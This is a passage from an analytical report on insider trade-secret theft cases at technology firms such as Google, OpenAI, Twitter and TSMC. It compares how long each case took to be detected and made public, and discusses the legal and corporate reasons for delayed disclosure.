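| Hanjuan Jin, Motorola | 26 Feb 2007 | 28 Feb 2007 | Mar 2008 | Mar 2008 or soon after | About 1 year | Convicted of theft only, 2012 |
| Xu, IBM | By May 2014 | By Mar 2015 | 7 Dec 2015 | Dec 2015 or later | At least 19 months | Guilty plea, May 2017 |
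| Ding, Google | 21 May 2022 | 29 Dec 2023 | 6 Mar 2024 | 6 Mar 2024 | 655 days | Convicted Jan 2026, espionage counts overturned Aug 2026 |
| Xinjiang Jin, Zoom | Jan 2019 | Unconfirmed | Dec 2020 | Dec 2020 | Almost 2 years | Outside US custody |
| Aksenov, ASML and NXP | Jan 2023 | Unconfirmed | Probably Aug 2024 | By Dec 2024 | Almost 2 years | Convicted Jul 2025 |
| Four engineers, TSMC | Aug 2023 | By 8 Jul 2025 | Jul 2025 | By 5 Aug 2025 | About 2 years | Convicted Apr 2026 |
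| The Ghandalis and Khosravi, Google | By Aug 2023 | Aug 2023 | Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | At least 2½ years | No known verdict |
| Abouammo and Alzabarah, Twitter | Dec 2014 | Late 2015 | Nov 2019 | 20 Oct 2018 | 3 years 10 months | Abouammo convicted Aug 2022, Alzabarah abroad |
| Doxer, Akamai | 22 Jun 2006 | By Sep 2007 | 6 Oct 2010 | 6 Oct 2010 | 4 years 3 months | Guilty plea, Aug 2011 |
| Hao Zhang, Avago and Skyworks | Sep 2008 | Autumn 2011 | Indicted by Apr 2015 | May 2015 | 6 years 8 months | Convicted Jun 2020 |
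| Weibao Wang, Apple | 2016 | Spring 2018 | Apr 2023 | May 2023 | Almost 7 years | Abroad, untried |
| Kim, Samsung | 2016 | Unconfirmed | By Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | About 7 years | Convicted, sentenced Feb 2025 |
| Wang Weijing, Huawei | Before 2012 | Unconfirmed | 8 Jan 2019 | Jan 2019 | Over 7 years | No known verdict |
| Li, Verizon | Aug 2012 | Unconfirmed | Jul 2024 | Jul 2024 | Almost 12 years | Guilty plea, Aug 2024 |

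The table lists Abouammo and Alzabarah in one row because one investigation covered both. It omits Fujian Jinhua, the Ericsson engineer and the ten people charged in South Korea in December 2025 because the dates of the first alleged acts in those cases are unconfirmed.

The median is based on only seventeen cases, and the gaps for Xu, the Ghandalis and Wang Weijing are minimums. If Xu took IBM's code more than about five months before he resigned, the median would rise, to at most the 46 months of the Twitter case. Two newly revealed cases with long gaps would raise the median to at least two and a half years.

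Prosecutors alleged that a state was involved in ten of the cases. The median delay was nearly three years for those cases and two years for the other seven. A state's role may take longer to investigate, but groups this small could differ that much by chance.

Eleven of the 17 cases have reached a first verdict or guilty plea, typically about a year and a half after the first public account. Appeals can take much longer. The Supreme Court's ruling on Abouammo's false invoice, described in Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026), came more than 11 years after he first looked up the dissident's account.

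### Google and OpenAI, day by day

The Justice Department alleged that Linwei Ding made his first upload on 21 May 2022, and it made the charges public on 6 March 2024. The 655 days between those dates divide as follows:

- 566 days passed before Google's investigator questioned him on 8 December 2023 about 66 uploaded files.
- Google then closed its inquiry, and 21 days passed before an outsider's tip reopened the matter on 29 December.
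- Google took seven days to refer the case to the FBI.
- Prosecutors brought charges 61 days after the referral.

The table uses the tip as the discovery date because the earlier inquiry had not uncovered the theft. By that measure, the theft went undetected for 587 days, and Google and the FBI knew about it for 68 days before the public did. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that the tip reached Google three days after Ding resigned.

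DIGITIMES's *Chinese ex-Google employee stole company's AI secrets* reports that Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing on 14 December, six days after Google's investigator questioned him. Without the tip, he would probably have left on 7 January with the inquiry closed. Even the December alert came seven months after the copying had stopped.

At OpenAI, the recorder was discovered on 30 September 2026, an estimated two days after it was placed. Agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan on 9 October, though The National dates the arrest to 8 October. Prosecutors unsealed the complaint on 13 October, the day he first appeared in court and an estimated 15 days after the recorder was placed.

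The starting date could still change. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports that the recorder's built-in software was compiled on 28 September, which suggests this device was not in place much before then. But prosecutors later said they had found recordings of OpenAI meetings held in September. If an earlier device made them, the gap could be as long as six weeks.

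About six weeks before the recorder appeared, Alfozan had also allegedly asked an internal OpenAI tool about meeting rooms and visits by outside partners. OpenAI did not immediately answer Fortune's question about whether those queries had raised an alert. The evidence may therefore have been in the company's logs well before anyone found the recorder behind the television.

The investigators had good reasons to move quickly. Alfozan may have realised by 6 October that OpenAI was watching him. Security staff had removed a second recorder from his unattended bag on 5 October, and the next day he collected the bag and sent the company a list of items that he said someone had stolen from it. Prosecutors also cited Ali Alzabarah's escape in the Twitter case when they asked to keep Alfozan in jail, AFP reported.

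### Who noticed first

| Who noticed first | Cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | Alfozan, Jizhong Chen, Xiaolang Zhang, TSMC, the Ghandalis and Khosravi, Hao Zhang, Weibao Wang | 15 days to almost 7 years |
| An outsider who told the employer | Ding | 655 days |
| An intelligence agency | Twitter, Wang Weijing | 3 years 10 months, and over 7 years |
| A border search | Hanjuan Jin | About 1 year |
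| Undercover agents | Xu | At least 19 months |
| The foreign government approached | Doxer | 4 years 3 months |
| Unconfirmed | Xinjiang Jin, Aksenov, Kim, Li | Almost 2 to almost 12 years |

Some of these labels are debatable. Google staff noticed Ding's uploads before the outsider called, so his case could belong in the top row. Someone may have noticed Xu before the undercover agents approached him.

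The seven cases that employers found took a median of two years to become public, compared with almost three for the six that someone else found. This difference is only weak evidence in favour of company security. Pairing each employer case with each of the other six gives 42 comparisons, and the employer case became public sooner in 26 of them. Chance alone would give 21 on average, and 26 or more about a quarter of the time.

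The employer cases also differ widely in speed. In the three fastest, Alfozan, Chen and Xiaolang Zhang, the company caught the employee while he still worked there and was soon due to fly abroad. Apple discovered the extent of Weibao Wang's access after he had left, and Avago learned about Hao Zhang from patent applications more than two years after he moved to Tianjin. Whether the person was still employed when caught seems to matter more to a case's speed than who caught him.

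Cases are not always announced quickly, even when the suspect is about to leave the country. Customs officers stopped Hanjuan Jin as she boarded a plane to China, but prosecutors did not charge her for a year. Agents had the documents, so prosecutors could take their time.

### Undetected, then unannounced

For ten of the cases, the discovery date is firm enough to separate the time before anyone noticed from the time between discovery and public disclosure.

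| Case | Undetected | Known but unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Alfozan | 2 days | 13 days |
| Jizhong Chen | Less than a day | Under 3 weeks |
| Xiaolang Zhang | 2 days | About 10 weeks |
| Hanjuan Jin | 2 days | About 1 year |
| Ding | 587 days | 68 days |
| TSMC | About 23 months | About 4 weeks |
| Twitter | About 1 year | Almost 3 years |
| Doxer | Up to 15 months | At least 3 years |
| Hao Zhang | About 3 years | About 3½ years |
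| Weibao Wang | About 2 years | About 5 years |

In eight of the ten cases, more time passed between discovery and public disclosure than before discovery. The exceptions are the Ding and TSMC cases, and Hao Zhang's would be a third if the count began with the planning notes of 2006. Better monitoring would therefore have done little to make most of these cases public sooner, although it could have limited what the insiders took.

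The Twitter figures need caution because the late 2015 warning was about Alzabarah, and it is unconfirmed when investigators first learned of Abouammo's lookups. The Twitter case is the only one of the 17 in which the public heard about the alleged spying before any arrest or charge. Engadget (2018) relayed the New York Times' account on the day it appeared, more than a year before prosecutors filed charges.

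### What keeps a known case quiet

Sealed search warrants account for much more of the delay than sealed charges, which add little. Agents searched Weibao Wang's home in June 2018, and the public heard nothing for almost five years. His indictment stayed sealed for only about a month, and a judge unsealed Ding's the day after the grand jury returned it.

Continued surveillance explains part of the delay in the undercover cases. The FBI watched Elliot Doxer's dead drop from October 2007 to March 2009 because each delivery added evidence. He was arrested 19 months after the last visit, and the reason for that delay is unconfirmed. Xu's undercover contacts let him continue for nine months after his first sample of code, which gave them a full working copy and his own account of his customers.

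Intelligence agencies sometimes prefer to protect their sources and keep watching a suspect. The Western officials who warned Twitter may have been protecting a source, though nobody has said so publicly.

The influence of diplomacy is harder to show. A government may not want to accuse a partner during trade or security talks, but officials seldom record that as a reason for delay. The public filings do not attribute the four years between the Twitter warning and the charges to relations with Saudi Arabia. Diplomacy can also make a case public sooner, as when Sweden expelled two Russian diplomats over the Ericsson case.

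Companies have the most control over the timing before they contact the authorities. A company may delay because it fears exposing the secret at a trial, embarrassment or a fall in its share price, or because it wants to finish its own inquiry before accusing anyone. Google and OpenAI went to the FBI within days. The date Avago did so is unconfirmed, so the three and a half years in Hao Zhang's case cannot be divided between the company and the investigators.

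The limitation period, the time allowed for bringing charges, sets a rough outer limit on the delay. For most federal crimes it is five years, and prosecutors sometimes use nearly all of it. Weibao Wang left Apple in April 2018, and a grand jury indicted him in April 2023. The earliest acts in Hao Zhang's individual espionage counts dated from March 2010, and he was under indictment by April 2015. Prosecutors must decide by the deadline, but they can put a difficult case aside for years before then.

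Several rules can extend the limit. For a conspiracy, the five years normally run from the last act, which is why Ping Li could plead guilty in 2024 to a scheme that began in 2012. A court can pause the period for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from abroad. The period also pauses while a suspect is fleeing from justice. An indictment obtained in time generally remains valid while it is properly sealed. A defendant can also agree to extend the period, as Abouammo did.

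### Whom a company has to tell

American companies generally have no duty to report an insider theft to the police. Concealing a felony is a federal crime, but only if someone takes an active step to hide it. The main exception is for companies cleared to hold classified government information, which would include any AI laboratory with such a clearance. These companies must promptly report actual or possible espionage at any of their sites to the FBI.

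South Korea has a stricter rule, under which a company that holds one of the country's designated core technologies must report a leak to the government and the intelligence service. This makes sense for a law that protects technology in the national interest, since the owner's wish for privacy is only one consideration.

The newer rules on AI are narrow. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) makes developers of the most advanced models report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. Those reports do not have to be public, and a recorder behind a television may not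 count as a cybersecurity breach.

Investors have a stronger claim to be told. Since 18 December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required most companies listed in the United States to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The definition of a cybersecurity incident covers unauthorised activity on a company's information systems, so an employee's secret uploads could qualify. The Attorney General can delay the disclosure if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

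Google received the tip about Ding 11 days after that rule took effect, but the public first heard of the theft from prosecutors. Google's parent company, Alphabet, evidently did not consider it material. That is a defensible judgement for a company of its size, and it suggests the rule may reveal little about thefts from the largest firms. The same theft could be material to a start-up whose value depends on one method. Privately owned companies do not have to file these reports, though their contracts may require them to tell investors about a theft.

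Every US state requires companies to notify people when someone improperly obtains certain personal information, typically a name together with a social security or bank account number. These laws generally don't cover the email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the Twitter case. Current European data protection law does cover them and requires companies to warn people at high risk, but it took effect in May 2018, after the Saudi lookups.

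Twitter had little proof to give users when it warned them in 2015 without mentioning the employee. According to Mediaite's *Stunning NYT Report Reveals Saudi Troll Farm, Suspected Saudi ‘Mole’ at Twitter*, the company's forensic check found no evidence that Alzabarah had given data to the Saudi government. Accusing him by name on that basis could have been unfair, but Twitter could have told the users, without naming him, that an insider had opened their accounts.

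OpenAI announced in a post on X that it had dismissed Alfozan and referred the case to the FBI, according to Zee News' *OpenAI finds hidden recording device in office, employee arrested after FBI referral*. No general American law would have required OpenAI to disclose the case if the FBI had decided not to pursue it.

### Why few cases from 2025 and 2026 are known

If 17 thefts began on 1 July 2025 and took exactly as long to become public as the 17 cases in the table, four would be public by 5 December 2026, 17 months later. The ninth would become public in mid-2027 and the last in 2037.

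Suppose another 17 cases began on 1 July 2026. After five months, three would be public. Someone counting cases today would find seven of the 34, about one in five, and might conclude that insider theft was rare in those years.

Only one case in the table, Alfozan's, began in 2025 or 2026. At the same rate, one known case would imply about five in total. But an estimate based on a single case is very uncertain, and the true number could be anywhere from one to more than 25.

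Even a factor of five is probably too low, because a list compiled today over-represents cases that became public quickly. The five cases that began before 2013 have had at least 14 years to become public, and they took a median of six years and eight months. The four known to have begun since 2022 took a median of just under two years. Detection may have improved, but a theft that began in 2022 and takes as long to become public as Li's will not be known until 2034. If recent thefts became public at the pace of the five oldest cases, only about one in ten of the hypothetical 34 would be known by now.

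This correction works only for thefts that eventually become public. If another 34 began in the same two years and nobody ever noticed them, the observer would still count seven and could not know that the true total was 68. The correction also misses cases that a company discovers and settles privately.

Some cases have probably gone undetected, though the number is unknown. Motorola, Twitter and Google all had logs of the conduct, but in each case someone outside the company raised the alarm. Motorola's insider was stopped in a random customs check and Google's had appeared on a public stage, both of which a more careful person could have avoided.

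According to prosecutors, Alfozan's notes suggested that he meant to collect his devices before he left OpenAI. If he had removed the recorder a few days after he allegedly planted it, and nobody had looked behind the television before then, there would probably be no case.
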